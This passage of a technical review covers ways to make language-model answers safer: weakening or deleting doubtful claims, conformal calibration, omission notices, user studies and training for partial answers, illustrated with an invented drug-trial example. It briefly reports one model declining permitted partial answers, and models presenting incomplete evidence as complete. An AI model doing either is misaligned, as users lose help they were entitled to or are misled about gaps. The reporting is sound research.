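Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. Because it applies to fewer people, "born in London" has a higher information score (0.39) than "born in England" (0.28). Weakening the first claim to the second therefore keeps about 70% of its information. Coverage is the total information in the final answer divided by the total in the draft.

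The measure is rough. On 500 test claims, it differed by 0.135 on average from estimates by an AI agent that could search the web. It also doesn't account for what the reader needs. Many trials exclude people with kidney disease, so c3 would score low on information even though it matters most to a patient with the disease.

The other measure is risk, the share of the remaining claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. Each cut-off produces one pair of coverage and risk, and plotting the pairs for all cut-offs gives a risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve is the average risk over the range of coverage, so lower is better. Here is an invented example:

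| Information kept | Risk with deletion | Risk with weakening |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 2% |
| 50% | 8% | 5% |
| 75% | 14% | 9% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

Averaging the rows gives 11.5% for deletion and 9% for weakening, an improvement of about 22%.

Goren and colleagues' best result came from biographies written by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, where weakening lowered the area from 11.64% to 7.49%. This is a relative improvement of 35.61%, but the average risk fell by only about four percentage points. Across five models, the average relative improvement was 20.68% on biographies and 13.24% on LongFact, a set of questions from 38 subject areas.

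The ladder seems to matter less than rewriting one claim at a time. In a simpler method, the model revised each doubtful claim without a ladder, and selective abstraction improved on this by only 7% on biographies and 8% on LongFact. Asking the model to revise its whole answer at once did worse. When both methods kept the same amount of information, the risk on biographies was on average 11 points higher with whole-answer revision than with selective abstraction.

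### When weaker answers are worth reading

A strict cut-off can produce claims that are true but hardly worth stating. The open model gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor in which Wikipedia didn't support 70% of the claims. At a cut-off of 98, that share fell to 17%, but only 18% of the information remained. The draft's statement that he died at 94 became "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

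Goren and colleagues also had a language model compare the usefulness of 100 original answers and their weakened versions, without telling it which was which. It preferred the weakened answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, and called the rest ties. But for answers from GPT-5.2, it preferred the original 12 times and the weakened answer 3 times. GPT-5.2 made fewer errors, so weakening often removed detail without fixing anything. As models improve, a system should probably weaken fewer claims.

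Weakening a claim rarely makes neighbouring claims unclear, because the weaker claim still gives them something to refer to. In ten biographies, Goren and colleagues found 114 cases where one claim relied on another for context, and only four became unclear at any cut-off. Merging can still cause errors. One draft stated that the American football player Darrius Heyward-Bey won the Biletnikoff Award, which goes to the top college receiver. The final text no longer said this, but it kept a sentence explaining that the award "highlights the level of competition he faced". That sentence still connects him to the award, and no one had scored that connection.

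The method is also slow. With gpt-oss-120b, a biography took 281 seconds on average, up from 109.

### Calibrating on single claims

Goren and colleagues calibrate the cut-off on claims instead of whole answers. For each claim in the past answers, they record the lowest cut-off at which the system would pick a correct version, or 0 if the original was correct. Suppose a draft said Curie was born in Kraków, Poland, with a score of 60, and the weaker version "in Poland" scored 85. Any cut-off below 60 keeps the wrong city, so they record 60. They then sort these values and pick the cut-off by the usual conformal rule, with n as the number of claims.

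This limits only the share of false claims. GPT-5.2's biographies contain about 50 claims each, so a 5% limit would allow two or three false claims in each.

The proof also assumes that claims are exchangeable, although claims from one biography tend to be right or wrong together. Each calibration set in the tests had about 55 biographies. At 50 claims per biography, that is 2,750 claims, but they provide less information than 2,750 unrelated claims would, so the true error rate can differ from the target by more than the formula implies. Over 500 test runs on each dataset, the average risk was close to the target, with some variation between runs.

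### One claim that covers several answers

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme build the weaker claim from the different answers a model gives to the same question. They ask the question 100 times and group the answers that mean the same thing. They start a set with the most common answer, then add the answers closest to it in meaning until the set covers a chosen share of the 100 responses. A language model then writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and none outside it.

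Suppose we ask a model 100 times for the largest city in the United States, and it answers Los Angeles 45 times, New York 30 times and Chicago 25 times. Los Angeles and New York together cover 75% of the answers, so if that is the required coverage, the claim becomes "a coastal city". This is true, since the largest city is New York, whereas "possibly Los Angeles" only adds a hedge to the wrong answer.

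Jiang and colleagues choose the share with Learn Then Test, a method that runs a statistical test on each candidate setting and keeps those for which the test rules out too high an error rate. Unlike simpler conformal methods, it doesn't require errors to fall steadily as the claims get weaker. They may not fall steadily here, because a language model writes each claim separately and a claim meant to be weaker doesn't always follow from the one before.

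On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the small model Llama 3 8B was more accurate with this method than when it refused to answer if unsure. When its answers were vague enough, it also beat GPT-4o, which got 38.2% of the questions right. But GPT-4o had to give exact answers, while the scoring for Llama accepted any vaguer answer consistent with the correct one. For example, when asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, Llama wrongly answered "Kyiv". The vaguer answer "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" counted as correct, though it tells the user little more than the country.

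Sampling 100 answers per question takes a lot of compute, so Jiang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B to rewrite a claim in one step, using 3,770 examples from the full procedure. The rewriter takes a claim and a required level of confidence, from "guess" to "certain". On biographies, the share of supported claims rose with the required level, while the model without this training didn't follow the levels consistently. That share counts a vague true claim as much as an exact one, so it doesn't show how much detail the rewriter removed. A developer would need to calibrate the rewriter separately, because the original guarantee applies to the full procedure.

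### Safer but still unsupported

Both methods aim to make claims more likely to be true, but neither checks them against a document the user supplied. Claim c5, that drug B lowers systolic pressure by 6 mmHg, shows the difference. The scores for its weaker versions are invented.

| Version of c5 | Score | Supported by the trial report? |
|---|---|---|
| B lowers systolic pressure by 6 mmHg | 0.70 | No |
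| B lowers systolic pressure by 3 to 9 mmHg | 0.85 | No |
| Drug B also lowers blood pressure | 0.97 | No |

At a cut-off of 0.88, the strictest in the earlier example, selective abstraction would keep "drug B also lowers blood pressure". This is safer than the original claim because it is true whether the reduction is 2 mmHg or 12. But a statement follows from the report only if it is true in every situation that fits the report. The report also fits a situation where B has no effect, so it can't support even the weakest claim that B works.

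The weaker claim could also mislead, because the word "also" after A's result suggests that the trial tested both drugs. Without B's figure, nothing supports c6, the claim that A beats B, so a filter that deletes claims with missing premises would have to check whether a weakened premise still supports the claims that depend on it.

Weakening a claim can make it supported if the document contains a less specific version. If the draft said that A lowers pressure by 9.4 mmHg and the report gives 9, the system could write "about 9 mmHg". For answers from a document, a better rule is to check each version of the claim with an entailment model, keep the most specific one that the document supports, and delete the claim if the document supports none of them.

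### When the source names only a category

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, studied pages that support only a weaker answer. They asked models which disease a drug treats. For lovastatin, the expected answer was an inherited form of hyperlipidemia (high levels of fat in the blood), but the page gave only "hyperlipidemia". The models chose from five diseases, usually from the same category, and the option "not enough information to tell".

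The sixth option, abstaining, was the right choice, but models chose it less often when the page named the disease's category. OLMo 2 7B abstained on 45.0% of questions when the page mentioned neither the disease nor its category, and on 18.1% when it named the category. After adjusting for how the models answered the same questions without a page, the difference averaged 13.8 points across three models, though one showed almost none. The models' answers were correct 84% to 95% of the time when the page named the exact disease, and 45% to 59% of the time when it named only the category.

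To confirm the cause, the researchers edited pages that did name the disease. Abstention was 17.4 points lower when they replaced the disease's name with its category than when they deleted the sentence. The same pattern appeared in questions about which species eat, infect or pollinate one another, where pages often name only the genus.

In one case, the page said that the antibiotic moxifloxacin treats pneumonia, and the expected answer was *Klebsiella* pneumonia. All five models tested chose another kind of pneumonia, one with a probability of 1.00. Some chose Legionnaires' disease, which moxifloxacin does treat, but the page didn't support that answer and the database behind the questions doesn't list it.

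Models were often confident in their wrong answers, so a confidence cut-off would keep most of them. A system that weakens only low-confidence claims would probably leave them unchanged too. A 14-billion-parameter model was no more accurate on these pages than the 7-billion version. Telling the models to abstain when the page named only a category raised abstention by 15.2 points on those pages, but also by 9.1 points on pages that named the disease.

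An important limitation of the test is that the options never included the category itself. A model could pick a specific disease or abstain, but it could not answer "hyperlipidemia". When Rayeed and colleagues let three models write their own answers to 40 such questions, between 17.5% and 45% of the answers named the category, and almost none named one of the wrong diseases from the multiple-choice list. Another 22.5% to 45% named some other disease. The researchers count a category answer as a failure because it presents the category as if it were the answer. But the category is exactly what the page supports, so naming it would work as a partial answer if the reply added that the page doesn't give the specific disease.

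A system can also look up the missing detail. Given the right category, a medical database produced a list of candidates that contained the answer 98.5% of the time. But finding the right category was hard, because pages mention many of them, such as side effects and other conditions. The best complete procedure recovered the answer for 26.8% of the questions.

### Sampling whole answers

Weakening and deletion both start from a draft that may be poor. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* describes a method that has the model write 20 complete answers and returns one that passes a calibrated score. The answer stays as the model wrote it, so it has no gaps or merging errors.

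An answer's score is the product of its claims' scores, as in Noh and colleagues' filter, but here each claim's score estimates how likely the claim is to be true if the earlier ones are. The draft about drug A would score 0.11, an answer with only c1, c2 and c3 would score 0.53, and one with only c1 and c2 would score 0.86. A cut-off of 0.5 rejects the draft and accepts both shorter answers. A cut-off of 0.6 accepts only the answer with c1 and c2, which omits the exclusion of people with kidney disease. Every claim that scores below 1 lowers the product, so an answer is more likely to pass if it leaves out limits with doubtful scores, even when those limits are true.

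If none of the 20 answers passes, the system needs something to return, so the researchers add a refusal that always passes. The refusal has a weight of 10% and the 20 answers share the other 90%, or 4.5% each. The system removes the answers that fail and draws at random from the rest according to their weights:

chance of refusing = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.045 × number of answers that pass).

| Answers that pass | Chance of refusing |
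|---|---|
| 20 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 0 | 100% |

The system therefore refuses more often on questions the model finds hard. It also refuses one time in ten when every answer is good.

To set the cut-off, the developer calculates, for each past question, the chance of drawing an answer with a false claim. If ten answers pass and two of them contain false claims, this is 2 × 0.045 ÷ 0.55, or about 16%. A stricter cut-off can raise this chance if it removes a correct answer first, so the developer uses the highest value at that cut-off or any stricter one. The developer then picks the lowest cut-off at which these values average at most α across the past questions and one imaginary question that always fails. As with the ordinary filter, this limits the share of replies with any false claim, and refusals count as correct. Calibration requires labels for all 20 answers to each past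 question. For about 630 biographies, GPT-5.4 labelled more than 12,000 answers.

The researchers compared this with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, which deleted whole sentences instead of smaller claims. Both methods met their targets. On mathematics problems, the filter left very many solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above. As the target rose, a larger share of the solutions that sampling returned were complete. Sampling works better than deletion on these problems because a solution with a missing step is of little use.

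The results for biographies were mixed. GPT-5.4 rated them for completeness, fluency and helpfulness. It rated the sampled biographies above the filtered ones at high targets when refusals were excluded, but the filtered ones did better overall when refusals were included. GPT-5.4 therefore rated a heavily edited biography above a reply of "I don't know who or what" the person is. The researchers caution that real users may feel differently. None of the three ratings measured accuracy, so a refusal got no credit for avoiding an error.

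The sampled biographies that weren't refusals were also slightly more likely than the filtered ones to contain a false claim. If a model has little information about a person, all 20 answers may be wrong, and sampling can't produce a better one.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) also samples several answers, but it returns a set that is likely to contain at least one correct answer, with a looser cut-off for harder questions. This suits tasks where a program can test each answer, such as writing code. A patient asking about drug A would have no way to tell which answer was right.

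### Choosing between the four actions

To decide whether a weaker claim is better than none, we can use a score that Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, designed for testing models. A wrong answer scores −1, no answer scores 0, and a correct answer scores up to 1, depending on how specific it is. If a claim has probability p of being true and would score G if correct, its expected score is

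p × G − (1 − p).

This is above zero only when p is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + G).

On their scale for dates, a correct day scores 1, a correct year about 0.54 and a correct century about 0.18, while an error loses 1. Suppose a model is 60% sure of the day Albert Einstein was born and 95% sure of the year. Giving the day has an expected score of 0.20 and giving the year 0.46, so it should give the year. A vaguer claim has to be more certain to be worth making. Giving an exact day is better than not answering if the day is more than 50% likely to be right, but a century has to be about 85% likely. In medicine, the penalty for an error may be far larger. If it is 10, even the year has to be about 95% likely.

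The choice also depends on whether a source supports the claim and what happens to the claims around it, and the formula accounts for neither.

| Action | When it fits | Example with drug A |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | The source supports no version of it, and the rest of the answer stays accurate without it | "B lowers systolic pressure by 6 mmHg" |
| Weaken it | The source supports a less specific version that still helps the user | "9.4 mmHg" becomes "about 9 mmHg" |
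| Regenerate the answer | Errors run through the draft or its claims depend on one another, and the model can sometimes write a good answer | A draft organised around a comparison with B |
| Abstain on that part | The source doesn't settle it, and another draft wouldn't change that | "Is A safe for people with kidney disease?" |

The answer to a yes/no question is hard to weaken. "A is safe for some people with kidney disease" is weaker than c4, but the report doesn't support it either, and a patient could easily take it as reassurance. Regenerating wouldn't help with that question or with the comparison, because the report has no data on either.

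## Telling the reader what was left out

When a system deletes a claim or abstains on part of a question, readers often can't see the gap in the answer unless something marks it. An omission notice marks the gap with a symbol or a few words. The simplest kind shows only that something is missing. A fuller one also identifies the unanswered part of the question, gives the reason and suggests where to look.

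The reason is useful because it affects what the reader should do next. In these examples, only the first matches the invented trial report.

| Why something is missing | Notice | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | "The trial did not test drug B" | Look for a trial that did |
| Conflicting evidence | "Two trials disagree about swollen ankles" | Compare the trials |
| Low confidence | "There may be a third side effect, but this system couldn't confirm it" | Check the report |
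| Restricted access | "You don't have access to the safety appendix" | Ask whoever controls it |

A system can easily give the wrong reason for an omission. For example, the filter deleted c3, the exclusion of people with kidney disease, only because of its low score. The report does state the exclusion, so a notice saying that the report doesn't describe who took part would be false. To avoid this, the system has to record which step caused each omission. It can give "no evidence" as the reason if the coverage check caused the omission, but only "couldn't confirm" if the filter removed a claim for its low score.

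A notice is also a claim, so the system should check it like any other. "The trial did not test B" is easy to check because the report states it. "The report has no figures for B" is harder because the system has to search the whole report to confirm it. An ordinary support score may reject such a notice even when it is true, as RAGAS did with honest remarks about missing information.

### What readers make of silence

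Notices would matter less if readers treated silence as a warning. Economic theory gives a reason they might. Suppose a company knows its product's quality on a scale from 1 to 5 and can show the rating or hide it, but can't lie. A company with a 5 will show it. Buyers then know that a hidden rating is 4 at most, so a company with a 4 does better by showing it too. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and a 2, until only companies with a 1 have nothing to gain from showing their rating, and buyers can take silence to mean a 1.

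Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied disclosure with a simple laboratory game between senders, who had private information, and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. The senders' expectations of how receivers would act were accurate on average, so they had good reason to stay silent.

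People who use chatbots rarely get that kind of feedback, because nobody tells them afterwards which side effect a filter deleted. Their task is also harder. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* points out that each sender in the 2021 game had only one attribute to show or hide, so receivers knew what was missing. But someone who reads that A lowered pressure by 9 mmHg at 12 weeks has to think for themselves to ask whether any patients were excluded.

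The senders differ from a filter in that they withheld bad news on purpose, while a filter deletes whatever scores too low, so even a very sceptical reader can misinterpret a filtered answer. If an answer about drug A omits kidney disease, a trusting reader may assume there was nothing to mention, as Grice's account of conversation would predict. A suspicious reader may assume that A harms people with kidney disease, but the answer supports neither conclusion.

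### Ways to mark a gap

| Form | Example | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | "A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg." | Nothing about the gap |
| A mark | "A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg. [..]" | Something is missing here |
| Highlighting | "A beats B", shaded orange | This claim is doubtful |
| A sentence for each unanswered part | "The trial did not test B, so it doesn't show which drug is better." | What is missing and why |
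| A structured field | Part: comparison with B. Status: unanswered. Reason: B not tested. | The same, in a form another program can use |

In Mohammadi's pilot, the instruction was to use the fourth form, but silence was also scored as acceptable. Unlike the other forms, highlighting keeps the doubtful claim visible.

### Do and Geyer's experiment

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) is the most direct comparison of these forms. Do and Geyer first showed six people three ways to remove doubtful text: without any mark, with "[..]", or with "[text removed due to uncertainty]". Most preferred "[..]" because they wanted to know that something was gone but found the longer mark distracting.

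The main experiment had 148 participants, each of whom saw one of five versions of the same ChatGPT biographies:

- the original text;
- the original with the doubtful claims highlighted in orange;
- the original with the reliable claims highlighted in blue;
- a version with the doubtful claims removed and "[..]" in their place;
- a version with the doubtful claims made vague, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

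The biographies came from the FActScore data and covered people whom almost no participant had heard of. They averaged 34 claims, of which 43% were false. Participants imagined that they were journalists writing about each person. They read four biographies, each with a link to the person's Wikipedia page, and after each one judged whether a claim from the original biography was true. The table shows the average results.

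| Version | Trust in the system (1–5) | Statements judged correctly | Perceived completeness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.22 | 78% | 3.45 |
| Doubtful claims highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 3.39 |
| Reliable claims highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 3.61 |
| Doubtful claims removed | 3.87 | 86% | 3.07 |
| Doubtful claims made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 3.43 |

Removing the doubtful claims or making them vague raised trust significantly compared with each of the other three versions. Do and Geyer conclude that these two methods also calibrate trust better than the original text, meaning that people accept true statements and reject false ones. The evidence for this is weaker. Participants judged more statements correctly with these versions than with the original, but not significantly more, and the only statistically significant difference was from the version with orange highlights.

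The poor result for the orange highlights is surprising, because they marked the false claims. A participant who followed them would have judged nearly every statement correctly. Participants may not have understood the highlights or believed them. This group also opened the Wikipedia link less often than the other groups (37% of the time, against 56% to 60%), though the difference could be due to chance.

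Participants rated the version with removed claims as the least complete, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Do and Geyer suggest that participants didn't notice the deletions because they knew nothing about the people described. Most chatbot users are in the same position, since they ask about things they don't know.

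These results don't show that a system can safely delete claims without telling readers, because the experiment marked every deletion with a visible "[..]". The filter was also close to perfect, because human annotators had decided which claims were false. A real filter deletes many true claims and keeps some false ones. Readers who assume that the remaining claims are true and the missing ones are false will be right if the filter is perfect, but they would be misled if it deleted a true limit such as c3.

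All participants worked at the same company, and about three-quarters had studied AI or worked with it. Do and Geyer warn against applying the findings to flawed systems or to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight. To test silent deletion, researchers would have to compare marked and unmarked gaps using a filter that makes realistic mistakes, and ask readers about the limits it deleted.

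### Leaving doubtful claims in view

Other experiments have had better results with highlighting. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared several designs with 208 participants across two experiments. Participants preferred and trusted a design that colours every phrase according to its factuality score, and they found its answers easier to check than plain text. But these ratings reflect how the design felt to use and don't show whether it helped people catch errors.

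*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) has a model highlight the facts in its answer that come from the question. When participants had little time, the highlights helped them recognise correct answers faster and more accurately. But when the model was wrong, the highlights tended to convince people that it was right.

Colours are also only as accurate as the scores they represent. In the draft about drug A, they would make the unsupported claim that A beats B look more reliable than the exclusion, which is supported.

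A system can also keep a doubtful claim and hedge it in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. For some participants, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For others, the hedge was impersonal, as in "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers added the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong.

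| Version | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Would use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer more questions correctly, but also made them less willing to use the system. Impersonal hedges did not significantly change any of these measures compared with unhedged answers. The hedges were unrelated to whether the answers were correct, so the improvement probably came from people being more careful. They reported searching the internet for 34% of the questions with a first-person hedge, compared with 23% of the others.

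Hedges did not fully protect people from wrong answers. When the AI was wrong and used a first-person hedge, participants answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 65% on the same questions for people who never saw an AI answer. This comparison is exploratory, but it suggests that a reader is better off not seeing c6 than seeing "I'm not sure, but A may beat B".

The wording also affected what people thought caused the problem. Participants who saw impersonal hedges were more likely to blame conflicting information or a hard question (51.5%, against 41.3% for first-person hedges). Those who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the AI's own limitations (20.7% against 7.4%). A notice should therefore state the actual cause. "The trial did not test B" correctly tells the reader that the evidence is incomplete, whereas "I'm not sure which drug is better" could lead the reader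 to give the same report to another chatbot.

Confidence labels are even more ambiguous. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what an AI's "confidence" meant. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One person thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer.

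Warren and colleagues then showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a confidence label or percentage, some with sources, and some with neither. These additions had a small effect on how people first rated the chatbot, but it disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever version they saw.

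None of these experiments tested a sentence that names an unanswered part of the question and gives the reason. The argument for such sentences is based on what the other forms leave out, so a developer should test them with users before relying on them.

### When the missing evidence is off limits

An answer can also have gaps because the system isn't allowed to access every source. A company's assistant, for instance, may search only the files that the person asking has permission to open. Those files can support every claim in its answer, and the citations can be accurate, even though a restricted file contains information that would reverse the conclusion.

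*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) measures how often models fail to tell the user that their evidence is incomplete. The benchmark has 72 tasks on company deals, compliance audits and security incidents, each with six invented documents. In 58 tasks, the user doesn't have access to an important document. In one of these, the user asks whether a deal involving a company called Westbridge MedTech should go ahead. The visible documents support proceeding with caution, but a restricted memo describes an uninsured liability that should stop the deal. One visible document states that it leaves out restricted files, so the model has evidence that they exist.

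The main measure is

unsafe completeness = incomplete tasks where the answer looks complete and has no correct notice ÷ all incomplete tasks.

A simple program that answers from the visible files without any notice gives a misleadingly complete answer 100% of the time by design, and one that always reports the gap does so 0% of the time. On the 21 incomplete tasks about company deals, a Claude Haiku model gave a misleadingly complete answer six times and GPT-4o did once. Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B never did, and none of the five models did on the compliance audits.

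The models were worse at explaining what was missing. Tallam scored their notices from 0 to 1 on whether they named the restricted files, the missing evidence and the affected claims. On the first two kinds of task, scores ranged from 0.35 for Llama to 0.77 for Claude Opus. On the security incidents, Claude Haiku declined to answer in 21% of cases where a partial answer was allowed. These results are preliminary. The first two sets of tests ran the models through different software, and the tasks follow a few templates that a model could learn.

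The notice that Tallam expects is a structured field, and the same format works for the comparison between drugs A and B.

| Field | Westbridge MedTech | Drug A compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Blocked | Unanswered |
| Missing evidence | Liability annex | B's effect in similar patients |
| Restricted files | The target's internal files | None |
| Affected claims | The recommendation, risk summary and warnings | c5 and c6 |
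| Reason | Company policy forbids a partial answer | The trial did not test B |

Another program can act on these fields, for example by searching for a trial that compares A with B or forwarding the Westbridge question to someone with access. It couldn't do either with a general disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. Tallam considers such disclaimers weak because they don't identify the limit on the evidence, the claims it affects or what to do about it.

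### A precedent in public records law

US government agencies have marked omissions for decades. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency that withholds part of a requested record must release the rest if it can reasonably separate the two. Since the Act was amended in 1996, the agency has also had to show how much it deleted. The Department of Justice's *Segregating and Marking Documents for Release* explains that a 2007 law also requires the agency to give the legal exemption it relies on. The agency must mark both the amount and the exemption at the place of the deletion if that is technically feasible.

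Under the guidance, agencies should not "white out" text, because readers can't easily see where text was deleted or how much. Agencies can instead black out the text or put brackets or a box around the space, with the exemption number beside it.

The rule on place and reason also works well for claim filtering, but the rule on amount is less useful. The length of a black bar shows how much of an agency's record the reader is missing, but a filter deletes text that a model wrote, some of it false, so the number of deleted claims mostly shows how bad the draft was. A reader who asks about drug A needs to know which questions the answer leaves open, but not that the draft contained three bad claims.

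### Clutter, trust and secrets

One objection to notices is that they make answers tedious to read. The biographies in Do and Geyer's experiment had about 15 false claims each. A notice for every deleted claim would take up more space than some of the facts that remained. Long notices can also be hard to understand. In *Complex Disclosure*, a later experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, senders had to report their information truthfully but could make the report as complicated as they liked. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time, and they benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them.

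Writing one notice for each unanswered part of the question, rather than for each deleted claim, solves most of this. Details such as search terms and scores can go behind a link. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that warns users about manipulative chatbot replies. In an early test, participants found warnings easier to understand when the information came in layers. They didn't want warnings that constantly demanded attention, but they used the extra information less when it took more effort to open. Anything that changes the meaning of the answer, such as the exclusion of people with kidney disease, should therefore stay in the main text.

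Developers may also worry that admitting gaps will make people trust the system less, and the evidence on this is mixed. People were less willing to use Kim and colleagues' search engine when it hedged in the first person. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), an earlier study from the group behind the colour-coding experiments, some participants first rated an answer with several errors as accurate, and their trust fell when factuality scores revealed the errors. But trust was higher when Do and Geyer replaced false claims with "[..]" than when they left the text unchanged, although this was partly because the remaining text was more accurate.

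A fall in trust can be appropriate, as it was in the 2024 study, where participants had trusted an answer that was full of errors. It becomes a problem when a notice makes people doubt the well-supported parts. A notice about one named part of the question seems less likely to do that than a general "I'm not sure".

The strongest objection applies to restricted material, because a notice can reveal a secret. If the assistant tells someone outside Westbridge MedTech that it can't show a liability annex, that person learns that the annex exists and can guess that it contains bad news. Public records law has an exception that lets an agency leave out the mark if the mark would harm the interest the exemption protects, for instance by interfering with an ongoing investigation. The Department of Justice expects such cases to be rare.

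A company could adopt a similar exception, but then some answers would look complete when they aren't. It could instead put the same sentence on every answer: "This answer uses only the files you have access to." Because the sentence appears whether or not anything is hidden, it doesn't reveal that a particular file exists. But it is less useful than a specific notice, so it makes sense only where the existence of a file is confidential. For decisions such as whether to approve a deal, the assistant could send every request to a person with full access. The trial report about drug A contains nothing secret, so its notices can be specific.

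### The finished answer about drug A

The user asked whether drug A works, whether it is safe for people with kidney disease, and whether it is better than drug B. The finished answer could read:

> In this trial, drug A lowered systolic blood pressure by 9 mmHg after 12 weeks. The researchers excluded people with kidney disease, so the report doesn't show whether A is safe for them. If you have kidney disease, it's best to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking it. The report also doesn't show whether A is better than B, because the trial did not test B.

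The first sentence combines c1 and c2. "Yes, it works" would overstate the result, since the trial measured only blood pressure and only at 12 weeks. "In this trial" and the past tense limit the finding to the patients the researchers studied.

The second sentence is c3, which states a limit on the finding just before it. The system checks c3 against the report, then restores it under the rule that a finding keeps its limit. The sentence also explains why the safety question has no answer, which leads into the next sentence.

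The third sentence is the first notice, and it replaces c4, the claim that A is safe for people with kidney disease. It names the unanswered part in words close to the user's own. "Therefore" adds a link that wasn't in the draft, but the link is justified because the trial included no patients with kidney disease and the coverage check found nothing else about them in the report. The advice to ask a doctor or pharmacist tells the reader where to look for an answer without stating a new medical fact.

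The last sentence is the second notice, which replaces c5 and c6. The trial's omission of B was not in the draft, so a filter that used only the draft could not have produced this sentence. The information comes from the coverage check, which searched for B's effect and found that the researchers hadn't tested it. The sentence omits the draft's figure for B, 6 mmHg, because even with a warning it would give the reader an unsupported number to compare with A's 9 mmHg.

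## Training models to give partial answers

The system that produced the finished answer about drug A needs a coverage check, a splitter, a scorer, a filter and a merging step. A developer can instead train the model to write such an answer directly. Mohammadi found that when the model has reference material, an instruction in the prompt already prevents most unsupported claims. Training is more useful when the model answers from memory, because an instruction contains no information about which of the model's memories are wrong.

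### From checked answers to training examples

Most training methods of this kind build their examples in the same way:

1. The model answers a set of questions.
2. A program splits each answer into claims.
3. People or a stronger model label each claim against a reference.
4. The developer deletes the unsupported claims, hedges them, or puts a mark in their place.
5. The developer fine-tunes the model on the edited answers, which means training it further to produce answers like them.

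The draft about drug A could yield three different training answers. Each begins with "A lowers systolic pressure by 9 mmHg at 12 weeks. The trial excluded people with kidney disease."

| Edit | How the training answer ends |
|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing more |
| Hedge | "I'm not sure how much B lowers pressure." |
| Mark | "Unsure from here." |

All three keep c3, the exclusion of people with kidney disease. The filter deleted c3 for its low score, but step 3 uses labels instead of scores. The trained model won't have labels for new questions, however, and it may still leave out a limit like c3 if such claims were often wrong in its training answers.

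### Stopping where the model becomes unsure

Franzmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, use both deletion and marks. They train the model on edited versions of its own answers instead of reference answers, because earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it invent more. For example, a reference biography may give a birth date that the model never learned, and training on it teaches the model to give dates whether it knows them or not.

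The edit depends on the kind of question. In biographies, they treat the claims as independent and delete the wrong ones. In mathematics, medicine and coding, they assume that each step builds on the ones before, so they cut the answer at the first error and write "Unsure from here". This can also remove correct claims that come after the error. If the draft about drug A had stated c4, the claim that A is safe for people with kidney disease, before c3, the exclusion, cutting at c4 would have removed both.

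The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 labelled the claims with access to the reference answer. On 300 hand-labelled answers per subject, it mislabelled an average of 0.27 out of 9.6 claims per biography and 1.14 out of 7.9 lines per program.

A developer can also choose how cautious the trained model is. Franzmeyer and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by accuracy. A training example built from a less accurate answer has less text left after editing, so the model learns to attempt less. Each level of caution requires training a separate model.

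The experiments covered four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The most cautious version of Llama 3 70B, trained on all four subjects together, got 87% of its claims and steps right, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. But its answers included only 25% of the correct claims and steps a full answer needed, about half as many as after ordinary fine-tuning.

In another version, the model writes the whole answer and marks the doubtful part "Uncertain". The unmarked parts were about as accurate as the shortened answers, and the user could still read the doubtful part. The researchers didn't try this on biographies, because a model could add any number of uncertain claims about a person.

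### Stating what the model doesn't know

In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train models to say specifically what they are unsure of, which a general marker like "Unsure from here" doesn't do. GPT-4o checks each claim in an answer and rewrites the wrong ones as specific statements of uncertainty. For example, "She was born on August 15, 1974" becomes "I am not sure when she was born."

Fine-tuning on these answers teaches the model to express uncertainty, but not always about the right things. The researchers therefore make a bad version of each answer, which expresses uncertainty about the true claims and keeps the wrong ones. They then use direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. The edited answer ranks above the original, which ranks above the bad version.

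The table shows the average biography by Mistral 7B, a small open model.

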